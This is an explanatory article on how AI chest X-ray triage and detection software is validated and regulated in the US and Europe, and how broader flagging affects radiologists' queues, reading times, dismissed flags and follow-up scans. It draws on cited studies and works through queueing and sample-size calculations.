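The software can be less sensitive because it isn't allowed to rule patients out. At its strictest threshold, the effusion output has a sensitivity of 87.6%, which is useful for moving X-rays up the reading queue. If the software were used to rule patients out, about one effusion in eight would go unreported.

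The regulation also requires evidence of effective triage, such as a shorter time to review. To meet this requirement, the company timed the software on 303 X-rays with at least one of the findings and reported an average of 42.3 seconds. That figure measures the software's speed and doesn't show that any radiologist opened an image sooner.

The FDA's 510(k) database lists another clearance for Annalise Enterprise on 3 March 2026, without naming a finding. Annalise's maker is now called Harrison-AI Medical, and the clearance is probably for its brain CT software that flags suspected strokes, covered in AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage*. If so, the US list for chest X-rays has stayed at five findings since March 2023.

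US patients are missing less than the gap between five and 124 findings suggests. The triage regulation is for time-sensitive images, and many findings on a long list, such as an old scar, would never justify moving an X-ray forward in the queue. It also isn't clear how many other findings the company has submitted.

Other companies also test each finding separately. For a triage product that the FDA cleared in August 2023, Qure.ai tested pneumothorax detection on 613 X-rays and pleural effusion detection on 1,070.

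### How many positive cases a test needs

Only patients who have a finding count towards its sensitivity, so a huge test set is of little use if it contains few of them. The number needed is approximately

positive cases = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²

where s is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0009, or about 203 cases. If 0.5% of patients have the finding, a researcher would need about 40,600 consecutive X-rays to find that many.

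| Margin of error | Positive cases | X-rays at 5% prevalence | X-rays at 0.5% | X-rays at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 73 | 1,460 | 14,600 | 146,000 |
| 3 points | 203 | 4,060 | 40,600 | 406,000 |
| 1 point | 1,825 | 36,500 | 365,000 | 3,650,000 |

A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need more than a year to collect 40,600. Two radiologists spending three minutes each on every image would need about 4,060 hours between them.

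But testing 124 findings doesn't take 124 times as much work. The same 40,600 X-rays would provide at least 203 positive cases for every finding with a prevalence of 0.5% or more. Common findings therefore take fairly little extra work to test together, and the added work comes mainly from the rare ones. A smaller shared set has enough positive cases only for more common findings. The reader study of the 124-finding Annalise model used 2,568 cases, so a finding had to appear in about 8% of them to supply 203 positives.

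The Annalise clearances show how sensitivity estimates become less certain with fewer positive cases. In the 2022 test, 413 patients had a pneumothorax, and the margin of error for sensitivity was about 2 percentage points. Only 123 had a tension pneumothorax, for which sensitivity was 94.3%, with a confidence interval of 90.2% to 98.4%. The 2025 percentages for pneumoperitoneum are consistent with about 105 positive cases. Sensitivity at the strictest threshold was 87.6%, with a confidence interval of 81.0% to 93.3%.

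Passing a test also doesn't prove that the true accuracy is above the pass mark. The 2022 device needed an AUC above 0.95, according to Innolitics. In 2023, the fracture output, which is in the same product class, scored 0.954 (confidence interval 0.939 to 0.968), according to the FDA's clearance summary. If the same pass mark applied, the FDA accepted an estimate just above it, even though the true value could easily have been below it.

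### What enriched test sets leave out

Companies avoid collecting tens of thousands of X-rays by enriching the test set with positive cases. In the 2023 fracture test, 272 of the 589 patients (46%) had a fracture.

Enrichment doesn't by itself distort sensitivity or specificity, but the selected patients may differ from those in an ordinary worklist. For the 2022 test, the company identified its pneumothorax cases from the original radiology reports, so it was unlikely to include as a positive case any pneumothorax that the first radiologist had overlooked, even though an alert could help those patients most.

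The patients without the finding matter just as much, because a few hundred of them may include very few with an unusual look-alike, such as a large air-filled cyst that resembles a pneumothorax. An enriched set also can't directly show what share of flags will be correct in practice. Researchers can calculate this share for a given prevalence, but the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in ordinary patients.

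### One product, seven injuries

In *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, Gipson, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of the Annalise software at a trauma centre in Melbourne. The software could detect over 100 findings, of which they evaluated seven. The 1,404 patients had blunt injuries and were given a chest X-ray, usually while lying on their backs, and a CT scan within 24 hours of arriving. The CT report was the reference standard. The researchers compared the software with the routine report a radiologist had written before the CT scan. One author was also affiliated with Harrison.ai.

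The table gives sensitivity, then specificity. The last column is based on Cohen's kappa, which measures how much each reader agreed with CT beyond chance.

| Finding | Patients with it | Radiologists | Software | Better agreement with CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 172 | 33.1%, 99.4% | 39.2%, 99.8% | Software |
| Collapse of part of a lung | 37 | 10.8%, 99.9% | 36.1%, 98.5% | Software |
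| Rib fracture | 349 | 32.4%, 98.8% | 41.1%, 92.9% | No clear difference |
| Pneumomediastinum (air in the mediastinum) | 27 | 11.1%, 99.9% | 11.1%, 100% | No clear difference |
| Collarbone fracture | 79 | 54.4%, 99.8% | 55.7%, 97.2% | Radiologists |
| Shoulder blade fracture | 55 | 27.3%, 99.6% | 34.6%, 95.2% | Radiologists |
| Upper arm fracture | 31 | 67.7%, 99.9% | 32.3%, 99.4% | Radiologists |

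The software did worse than the radiologists on three kinds of fracture, for two different reasons. It found slightly more collarbone and shoulder blade fractures but raised many more false alarms (37 compared with 3 for collarbones, and 64 compared with 5 for shoulder blades). A higher threshold might fix this. The software found 10 of 31 upper arm fractures, and the radiologists found 21. A lower threshold would catch more of these but add false alarms.

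The comparison wasn't entirely fair to either side. The radiologists may have seen separate X-rays of the shoulder or known where the patient was hurt. But they may also have noticed collapsed areas of lung and left them out of the report because they didn't seem important after an accident.

The software's 39.2% sensitivity for pneumothorax is far below the 93.9% in the 2022 FDA application. The patients were different, but the reference standard is probably the main reason. CT shows small pockets of air that are often invisible on an X-ray of someone lying down, and the radiologists found only a third of them. When radiologists set the reference standard from the X-ray itself, most of those cases don't count as misses.

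These results are strong evidence that testing the platform as a whole is not enough. The network, the patients and the type of X-ray were the same for all seven injuries, yet the software's performance ranged from better than radiologists to clearly worse. Testing it only on pneumothorax would not have revealed that it missed two-thirds of upper arm fractures.

### Seven products, one cancer

Hospitals can't compare products if each company tests on its own images, even if it tests every finding. A study by Ahmed Maiter and colleagues in Sheffield, published in *Radiology* in May 2026, tested seven products on the same 5,235 X-rays. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* describes these as consecutive X-rays of adults referred from primary care for any reason, so the researchers had not enriched the set with cancer cases. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’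 with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that 72 patients had a confirmed lung cancer visible on the X-ray.

| | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% (15 of 72) | 77.8% (56 of 72) | 59.7% (43 of 72) |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 28.4% | about 37% |

AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* gives AUCs from 0.80 to 0.94 for the AI products. Three found more cancers than the radiologists' reports and four found fewer. Agreement between the products was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best product was clearly better than the worst, but the order of those in between is less certain because, with 72 cancers, the margin of error for sensitivity is almost 10 points.

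The errors also matter for how researchers should test a broad model. In an 86-year-old woman with a classic sign of lung cancer, one product outlined the right area but labelled it as collapse of part of the lung. Another product labelled a patient's lung nodules as an infection. A test that checked only whether the software had found an abnormality would count both as successes, but a doctor who believed the second label might prescribe antibiotics and wait. Similarly, 71% of the median product's false positives were other diseases that the software had mistaken for a tumour.

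An earlier comparison of seven algorithms was more favourable. Diagnostic Imaging's *Four Out of Seven AI Algorithms Offer Better Lung Nodule Detection* suggests that radiology departments may one day require companies to take part in such comparisons before buying their products. For tuberculosis, WHO already relies on similar tests, in which FIND compares competing products on a common platform.

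### What the 2026 US decisions required

In 2026 the FDA moved somewhat towards testing broader groups of findings. The clearest example is qXR-Detect, which the agency cleared in January. It marks suspicious areas on the X-ray and assigns each to one of six categories, such as lung, bone or hardware, without naming a disease. The FDA's clearance summary gives an AUC for each category, from 0.879 for bone to 0.958 for hardware. Only hardware was above the 0.95 required of the Annalise triage device. The FDA evidently accepts a lower AUC for software that a doctor uses while reading the image.

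In return, Qure.ai had to show that the software helped doctors. Eighteen doctors read 301 X-rays with and without it. With the software, their average score, which gave credit for marking the right place, rose from 0.689 to 0.751, and false positives fell from 0.42 to 0.33 per image. The score rose by about 0.10 for bone but only 0.01 for hardware.

A result for a whole category can hide a weak finding, just as an average can. In Melbourne, the Annalise software's results differed widely between ribs, collarbones and upper arms, which would all fall under "bone". The qXR-Detect clearance also includes a plan for future updates, which Qure.ai can make without a new application.

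In September, the FDA cleared Chest XRay, DeepHealth's detector built on a foundation model. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) lists four categories: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the mediastinum and lung roots, and abnormalities of the pleural space. DeepHealth presents the model as a base for adding findings faster, but the US clearance covers only these four categories. As a 510(k) device, Chest XRay had to be substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. The company's announcement gives no accuracy figures.

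A Breakthrough designation gives a device a faster FDA review but doesn't allow the company to sell it. 24x7's *AI Multi-Triage Solution Earns FDA Breakthrough Designation* explains that the FDA grants it to technologies that address an unmet need and may improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating diseases. The company has to make a plausible case for the device to get the designation, but it can provide the accuracy results needed for clearance later.

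Aidoc received two such designations for chest X-ray software in 2026. The one in June was for First Read, which drafts reports. Reuter describes a product for more than 100 findings, but the FDA granted the designation for four life-threatening findings, according to a footnote in Aidoc's announcement (2026). The larger number is therefore how many findings Aidoc plans to report.

Hall (2026), in *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software for Pneumomediastinum*, reports that the September designation was for triage of pneumomediastinum and collapse of a lung or lobe. The Melbourne study suggests a need for this, since the radiologists there reported only 3 of 27 cases of pneumomediastinum and 4 of 37 collapses. The Annalise software also found only 3 of the 27, but its AUC for pneumomediastinum was 0.872, so a lower threshold would probably have detected more.

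Many designated devices have not reached the market. Harrison.ai says 13% have marketing authorisation, according to Imaging Technology News (2025).

CT triage products suggest how the FDA might speed up reviews without abandoning tests. The Breakthrough designation let the agency review many findings in parallel within one application for Aidoc's abdominal CT product. Aidoc still ran a trial before applying, and AuntMinnie's *Aidoc files FDA submission for multitriage device* reports a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 98% across a range of findings. By June 2026, Aidoc was describing the product as cleared. a2z Radiology AI has clearance for ten findings on abdomen-pelvis CT in one product, after seven in an earlier one, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026).

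Reviewing findings in batches addresses much of the complaint about delay. A company can use the same images, radiologists and paperwork for ten findings and still publish a separate sensitivity and specificity for each. Very rare findings would still be difficult to validate, but a hospital could keep those outputs display-only while the company collects confirmed cases from routine use.

### European certificates

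In the European Union, an independent certification body reviews the manufacturer's clinical evidence before granting a CE mark. The rules don't set a fixed AUC for each finding. Annalise Enterprise CXR has a class IIb certificate, and its intended use is to identify "suspected findings" on chest X-rays, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. Britain also accepts CE marks. Hospitals in London, Surrey, north-west England and Scotland started using the software in 2022.

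European and British hospitals can therefore use many more outputs than US hospitals, but they have to do more of the checking themselves. All seven products in the Sheffield comparison had a CE mark, including the one that found only 15 of the 72 cancers.

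## How broader flagging changes the experts' workload

A hospital that switches on dozens of outputs also needs staff to handle the flags. Flags can change the order in which radiologists read X-rays, the number they read, the time they spend on each one, and the follow-up work, such as second looks, CT scans and referrals. Some of these may improve while others worsen. For example, software may move an X-ray showing a collapsed lung to the top of the worklist within minutes but also increase the radiologist's total working time.

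### Who waits when flagged X-rays go first

Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA used a queueing model to compare two schemes for hospitals that run several triage devices at once. Under the priority scheme, radiologists read every flagged image before any unflagged one, and take the flagged images in order of arrival. Under the hierarchical scheme, the hospital ranks the conditions by urgency, and radiologists start with the images flagged for the most urgent one.

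In one version of the model, the radiologist finishes the current image before turning to a newly flagged one. The average wait for a class of images is then

wait = R ÷ [(1 − B) × (1 − C)]

B is the share of the radiologist's time that goes to higher-ranked classes, and C is B plus the share that goes to the class itself. R is the average time a new arrival waits for the radiologist to finish the image already on the screen:

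R = ½ × sum over all classes of (images arriving per minute × average squared reading time)

Dividing by 1 − C accounts for images of equal or higher rank that are already waiting, and dividing by 1 − B accounts for higher-ranked images that arrive later but are read first.

Suppose one radiologist takes an average of 5 minutes to read a chest X-ray and is busy 80% of the time, so 0.16 X-rays arrive per minute. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones. The average squared reading time is then 2 × 5² = 50, so R is ½ × 0.16 × 50 = 4 minutes. Without triage, all X-rays are in one class and wait an average of 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 minutes.

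Suppose the software flags 14% or 42% of the queue. These are the shares of healthy patients who get a false alarm at the four-finding device's strict and sensitive settings, respectively. At 14%, flagged X-rays take up 0.14 × 0.8 = 0.112 of the radiologist's time. Flagged X-rays wait 4 ÷ 0.888 = 4.5 minutes, and unflagged ones wait 4 ÷ (0.888 × 0.2) = 22.5 minutes.

| Share of X-rays flagged | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged |
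|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 minutes |
| 14% | 4.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 42% | 6.0 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| 80% | 11.1 minutes | 55.6 minutes |
| All | 20 minutes | – |

The average over all patients is 20 minutes in every row, because changing the order doesn't make the radiologist faster. If the software flags everything, all the X-rays are in the same class and the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, as before.

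An unflagged X-ray waits longer even though the software never lowers its priority. It keeps its place among the other unflagged X-rays, but every flagged one that arrives while it waits goes ahead of it. If the software flags more X-rays, more of them go ahead.

False alarms also delay the patients triage is meant to help. At the strict setting, the device detects 90.7% of pneumothoraces. If the detected patients wait 4.5 minutes and the rest wait 22.5, the average wait for all patients with a pneumothorax is 6.2 minutes. The sensitive setting detects 97.1%, but the average wait is 6.7 minutes because the flagged queue is longer. The sensitive setting may still be safer, since it leaves 3% of these patients in the slower queue instead of 9%.

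Ranking the flags shortens the wait for the most urgent patients and barely lengthens it for the others. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes software used in Singapore that detects ten findings and sorts X-rays into four levels of urgency. The software rated 2.7% of 1,054 X-rays as critical, because of a suspected pneumothorax or free gas in the abdomen, and 41.9% as urgent. With those shares in the example above, all flagged X-rays would wait 6.2 minutes under the priority scheme. Under the hierarchical scheme, the critical ones would wait 4.1 minutes and the urgent ones 6.4. The remaining X-rays would wait about 31 minutes under either scheme.

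If the radiologist instead interrupts the current reading whenever a flagged X-ray arrives, flagged X-rays wait 0.6 minutes at the 14% share and the others wait 23 minutes. Mastrianni and colleagues also give a separate two-class formula for uninterrupted readings, but it produces these waits for interrupted readings, so uninterrupted readings need the general formula above.

### Urgent conditions that no device looks for

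Mastrianni and colleagues applied their model to brain scans, not chest X-rays. They simulated one radiologist who takes 30 minutes per scan. Patients could have a blocked brain artery, subdural bleeding or subarachnoid bleeding. The simulated AI devices had sensitivity and specificity between 91% and 94%, the averages for FDA-cleared products.

With a single device for blocked arteries and a radiologist busy 80% of the time, patients with a blocked artery saved the most time when the false-positive rate was about 20%. At that rate, the device delayed patients with subdural bleeding by less than about 15 minutes. As the rate rose further, the time saved for blocked arteries shrank and the delay for subdural bleeding grew to about 50 minutes.

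Adding a device for subdural bleeding turned that delay into a time saving and hardly affected the patients with blocked arteries. This supports broader flagging, at least when each device is accurate. But when the researchers added patients with subarachnoid bleeding, which neither device was meant to detect, those patients waited substantially longer. The researchers had ranked this condition as more urgent than subdural bleeding, but the ranking made no difference to patients whom no device flagged.

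False alarms sometimes helped these patients. The device for subdural bleeding analysed the same type of scan, so it moved some subarachnoid bleeds forward by mistake. With enough false positives, it saved time for patients with subarachnoid bleeding instead of delaying them, but saved less time for patients with subdural bleeding. A broad chest model could also help some patients by mistake, for example by flagging a rare disease as pneumonia.

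The model assumes that each device makes its errors independently and that a patient has at most one of the conditions on a given type of scan. Both assumptions often fail for chest X-rays. If the devices' errors overlap, fewer X-rays would be flagged than the model predicts, so the delay for other patients would be smaller. Real data have supported the earlier single-device version, but nobody has yet confirmed the multi-device version in a hospital.

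Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* that triage saves the most time in busy, short-staffed settings. In the chest example with 14% of X-rays flagged, a radiologist who is busy half the time would reach flagged X-rays only 2 minutes sooner than without triage. If the radiologist were busy 95% of the time, a flagged X-ray would wait about 5 minutes instead of 95, while an unflagged one would wait about 110.

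### Faster reports but no faster diagnosis

In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shorter wait for the report helps patients. Their trial covered 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners had requested at five NHS trusts in England. qXR, set up to report 29 types of finding, analysed every X-ray. On randomly chosen days, it also flagged suspected abnormal X-rays in the worklist so that staff could report those first.

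With prioritization, the median time to a report fell from 47 to 34 hours. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, but even among scans done within 14 days, the median was 8 days in both groups.

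This is probably because patients then waited for the next step. Hospitals had limited capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange scans, and only 172 patients had a CT scan on the same day as the X-ray. In an earlier, much smaller trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones straight to CT. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days. Moving an X-ray up the worklist therefore helps little with suspected cancer unless a scanner is free. A pneumothorax is different because a doctor can treat it as soon as somebody notices it.

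### Reading times

The time a radiologist spends on each X-ray can matter more than the order in which the X-rays are read. Unlike reordering, a change in reading time changes the average wait across all X-rays. In the 5-minute example, a 10% increase in reading time makes the radiologist busy 88% of the time instead of 80%, which doubles the average wait from 20 to 40 minutes. A 10% decrease shortens it to less than 12 minutes.

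The older studies disagree about whether software saves time. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* (Ajmera, Onkar and colleagues, 2023), three readers interpreted 4,476 X-rays without AI and again with it a month later. Average reading time fell from 13.4 to 10.6 seconds. The software combined more than 16 models, but readers only had to sort abnormalities into lungs, pleura and heart. They read the images outside normal clinical work, and the software's developer took part in the study.

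*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (2023) is more informative because it measured daily practice. Eleven radiologists read 18,680 X-rays over four months and could see the software's results during two of those months.

| Software's result | Without access to AI | With access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| At least one abnormality | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |
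| All X-rays | 14.8 seconds | 13.3 seconds |

Radiologists saved time only when the software found nothing. The averages imply that it flagged about 32% of the X-rays. If f is the flagged share and the times in each group stay the same,

seconds saved per X-ray = 2.3 × (1 − f) − 0.2 × f

This gives a saving of 1.5 seconds when the software flags 32% of X-rays, as in the study. The saving would be 1.9 seconds at 14%, 1.3 at 42% and only 0.3 at 80%. Longer lists of findings could therefore use up the time saved, even if every extra flag is easy to dismiss. The calculation is rough, since a normal X-ray with a false alarm may take less time than a truly abnormal one.

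Saving 1.5 seconds per X-ray cuts reading time by 10%, enough to shorten a busy queue considerably if the experts use that time to read more X-rays.

Software can also slow radiologists down. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (2022) reports that the median reading time in health screening rose from 14 to 19 seconds after centres introduced INSIGHT CXR. Only 11% of the participants had a chest abnormality, so there was little disease for the software to help find. If the average reading time rose by the same proportion, a radiologist who had been busy 80% of the time could no longer keep up.

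In another older study, six readers saved 3.9 seconds per report with software covering four findings. *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study* (Morton, 2022) reports the researchers' warning that checking for a slowdown would become more important as products moved from a handful of findings to comprehensive lists.

### Software that drafts the report

Newer systems save more time because they also draft reports. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Junior radiologists took an average of 120.6 seconds when they started from an AI draft and 147.6 seconds when they wrote their own report. For X-rays with three or more findings, the time fell from 197.6 to 165.1 seconds, which was a larger saving in seconds but a slightly smaller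 one as a percentage (16% compared with 18% overall). Senior radiologists still checked every report.

In the Singapore study by Sridharan and colleagues, the benefit fell much more steeply as the number of findings rose. Eight radiologists first reported the X-rays in the usual way. At least four weeks later, they reported the same X-rays from an AI-ordered worklist, with a tool that turned the findings they accepted into a report.

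| Findings on the X-ray | Median reporting time, usual way | Median reporting time, with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 minutes | 0.23 minutes | 88% |
| 1 | 2 minutes | 0.75 minutes | 63% |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 1.03 minutes | 48% |
| 3 or more | 2 minutes | 1.14 minutes | 43% |

The reported time savings are probably overestimates, because the AI session always came second and a different computer system recorded the times. The table also compares simple and complicated X-rays, not short and long lists of outputs. To measure the effect of breadth, researchers would have to give radiologists the same X-rays with three outputs switched on and then with thirty.

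The median time from the start of a reporting session to the finished report fell from 563 to 19 minutes for critical X-rays and from 672 to 64 minutes for normal ones. Reordering the X-rays alone can't shorten the wait for both. Sridharan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to faster reporting, but they introduced the worklist and the reporting tool together, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two.

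### How many X-rays still need a reader

Radiologists have fewer X-rays to read only if the hospital lets software set some aside. Changing the order or reading faster doesn't reduce the number. In the Dutch study, the reduction at the conservative threshold was 15%. In the queueing example, removing that share of X-rays would cut the average wait from 20 to about 11 minutes if they took as long to read as the others.

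Broader flagging adds more directly to radiologists' workload when they read only flagged X-rays, as Jiang and colleagues proposed for Yichang. A model that flags 42% of X-rays then gives them three times as many to read as one that flags 14%. The broader model should also find more disease, but the hospital doesn't have to make this trade-off under a triage scheme in which radiologists read every X-ray.

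### Flags that radiologists dismiss

*Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model* (Jones, Danaher and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few studies of a very broad model in daily practice. In late 2020, 11 Australian radiologists reported 2,972 consecutive cases with the Annalise software, which can flag 124 findings. They interpreted each X-ray first, then looked at the software's findings and recorded whether these changed anything.

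| Result | Cases | Per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist rejected at least one finding | 390 | 131 |
| Significant change to the report | 92 | 31 |
| Change in the patient's management | 43 | 14 |
| Recommendation for more imaging | 29 | 10 |

The software reported a median of five findings per case and found nothing in only 364 cases. If a radiologist needed 2 seconds to check each finding, checking five would take 10 seconds, about as long as a whole reading in some of the timing studies. Seven of the ten radiologists who answered a survey thought their reporting had become slightly slower, though they also had to record feedback for the study.

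About half of the cases (1,526) had at least one of the 34 findings that the software lists as critical. One of these is an enlarged heart, which the software reported 1,008 times. If a hospital moved all these cases forward, more than half of its worklist would be in the fast queue, so the 34 findings may be suitable for highlighting on the image but are too many for triage.

Radiologists rejected only 5.3% of the critical findings overall, but they rejected some types much more often, including 8 of 39 misplaced feeding tubes, 15 of 54 recent rib fractures and 4 of 11 tension pneumothoraces. The software sometimes wrongly flagged partly visible feeding tubes as misplaced, an error the company later tried to correct.

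The study doesn't show how often the radiologists were right, because nobody checked their decisions against an independent reference standard. The radiologists also judged for themselves whether a change was significant, and the share of changed reports ranged from 0.6% to 11.8% across radiologists. The company supplied the software, paid for an external statistician and employed several of the researchers.

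Dismissal rates are higher in more recent studies, even with shorter lists of findings. In Singapore, radiologists using ten-finding software removed at least one of its suggestions in 46.7% of cases and added a finding in 3.1%. Unlike the Australian radiologists, they had to accept or reject each suggestion to produce a report, which may have made them stricter.

In the English trial, the software and the final report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%. Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers re-examined most of these. The table gives their verdicts on the software's positive findings. It covers only X-rays with some disagreement, so it leaves out many correct flags that matched the final report.

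| Finding | Reviewers agreed with the flag | Reviewers rejected the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | 7,931 | 11,284 |
| Nodule | 1,306 | 5,783 |
| Enlarged lung root | 186 | 2,997 |
| Pleural effusion or a blunted lung angle | 1,935 | 2,827 |
| Enlarged heart | 1,425 | 2,141 |
| Widened mediastinum | 73 | 667 |
| Pneumothorax | 11 | 447 |
| Cavity | 40 | 257 |
| Other | 1,068 | 1,730 |

There were 28,133 rejected flags, or about 0.30 per X-ray in the trial. Opacities and nodules account for 61% of them, so removing several of the rarer findings would have saved little work. Reporters told Woznitza and colleagues that they could dismiss most false flags quickly. At 10 seconds each, dismissing all the rejected flags would take about 78 hours, spread over nearly 18 months and five hospital trusts. False flags add much more work when they lead to another test.

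### Scans and referrals after a flag

At the rate in the Australian study, a hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would recommend about one extra scan a day because of the software. Two of the lung abnormalities that radiologists had missed turned out to be cancer. Jones and colleagues didn't report the results of all 29 recommendations, so it isn't clear how many of the scans helped.

Ahmad and colleagues describe another older study, in which software rechecked X-rays that had been labelled normal. The software found overlooked abnormalities in 2.4% and had a false-referral rate of 14.0%, or roughly six false referrals for every abnormality found. A second look at the X-ray could rule out many of these false referrals before anyone books a scan.

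The reviewers in the English trial found something to act on in 4,994 of the 26,505 X-rays they re-examined (19%). The trial's abstract gives 6,750, which appears to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody re-examined. Most of the actions were for general practitioners, but 1,231 patients needed a CT scan or a referral for suspected lung cancer or a nodule. The original report had probably already recommended many of these scans and referrals, since the disagreement could concern a different finding on the same X-ray.

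Dismissing flags also carries a risk. Among the 558 people with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the reporter called normal but the software flagged as abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when the reporter and the software agreed that the X-ray was abnormal. The flag didn't necessarily concern the cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by the reporters. But these patients are a good reason to study which dismissed flags should be reviewed again.

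The trial can't show how many CT scans the software itself caused, because reporters could see its findings whether prioritization was on or off. Prioritization may have brought some scans forward. About 3.4% of patients had a CT scan within 14 days when prioritization was on and 3.0% when it was off, although the total number of scans was almost identical.

Emergency doctors may order more scans than radiologists would. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 20 X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax, to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. These doctors are often the first to interpret an X-ray there. The share of responses favouring a CT scan rose from 8.1% before the doctors saw the software's result to 26.7% afterwards.

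Most of the increase was in patients who had a pneumothorax. For the subtle cases, doctors initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times, then ordered a CT scan in 211 of those after seeing the flag. But every result the software displayed was correct, so the study couldn't measure how many scans false alarms would cause.

The survey probably also overstates the increase. For answers given before the doctors saw the software's result, the researchers counted only "not sure, I would order a CT" as a request for a scan, so a doctor who answered "yes" to pneumothorax and also wanted a scan counted as not wanting one. Their figure for scan requests rose by 5.7 percentage points even for X-rays without a pneumothorax, on which the software had marked nothing.

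### When there is no radiologist on site

In a hospital, a radiologist can compare the X-ray with earlier images and dismiss a weak flag in seconds, or arrange a scan if the finding looks real. At a screening site without a radiologist, staff who get a flag for a nodule or a widened mediastinum have to find a doctor to look at the X-ray and somewhere to send the patient. Bai and colleagues cite figures of 1.9 radiologists per million people in low-income countries and 97.9 in high-income ones.

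In the Nigerian tuberculosis programme, the software marked about 3,160 of 9,585 people's X-rays as abnormal. A radiologist who spent 5 minutes on each would need more than 260 hours, or over six full working weeks, to review them. The programme could skip the review and refer everyone flagged directly, but clinics would then have to examine all the false alarms as well.

A programme can instead start from the time its reviewers have. A remote radiologist who works 10 hours a week and spends 5 minutes on each X-ray can review 120. If the software flags 14% of people, that is enough to screen about 860 people a week. If a longer list of findings flags 42%, the same radiologist can support only about 290, unless the programme leaves some flags unreviewed. A shortage of CT appointments at the nearest hospital may further limit how many people the programme can refer.
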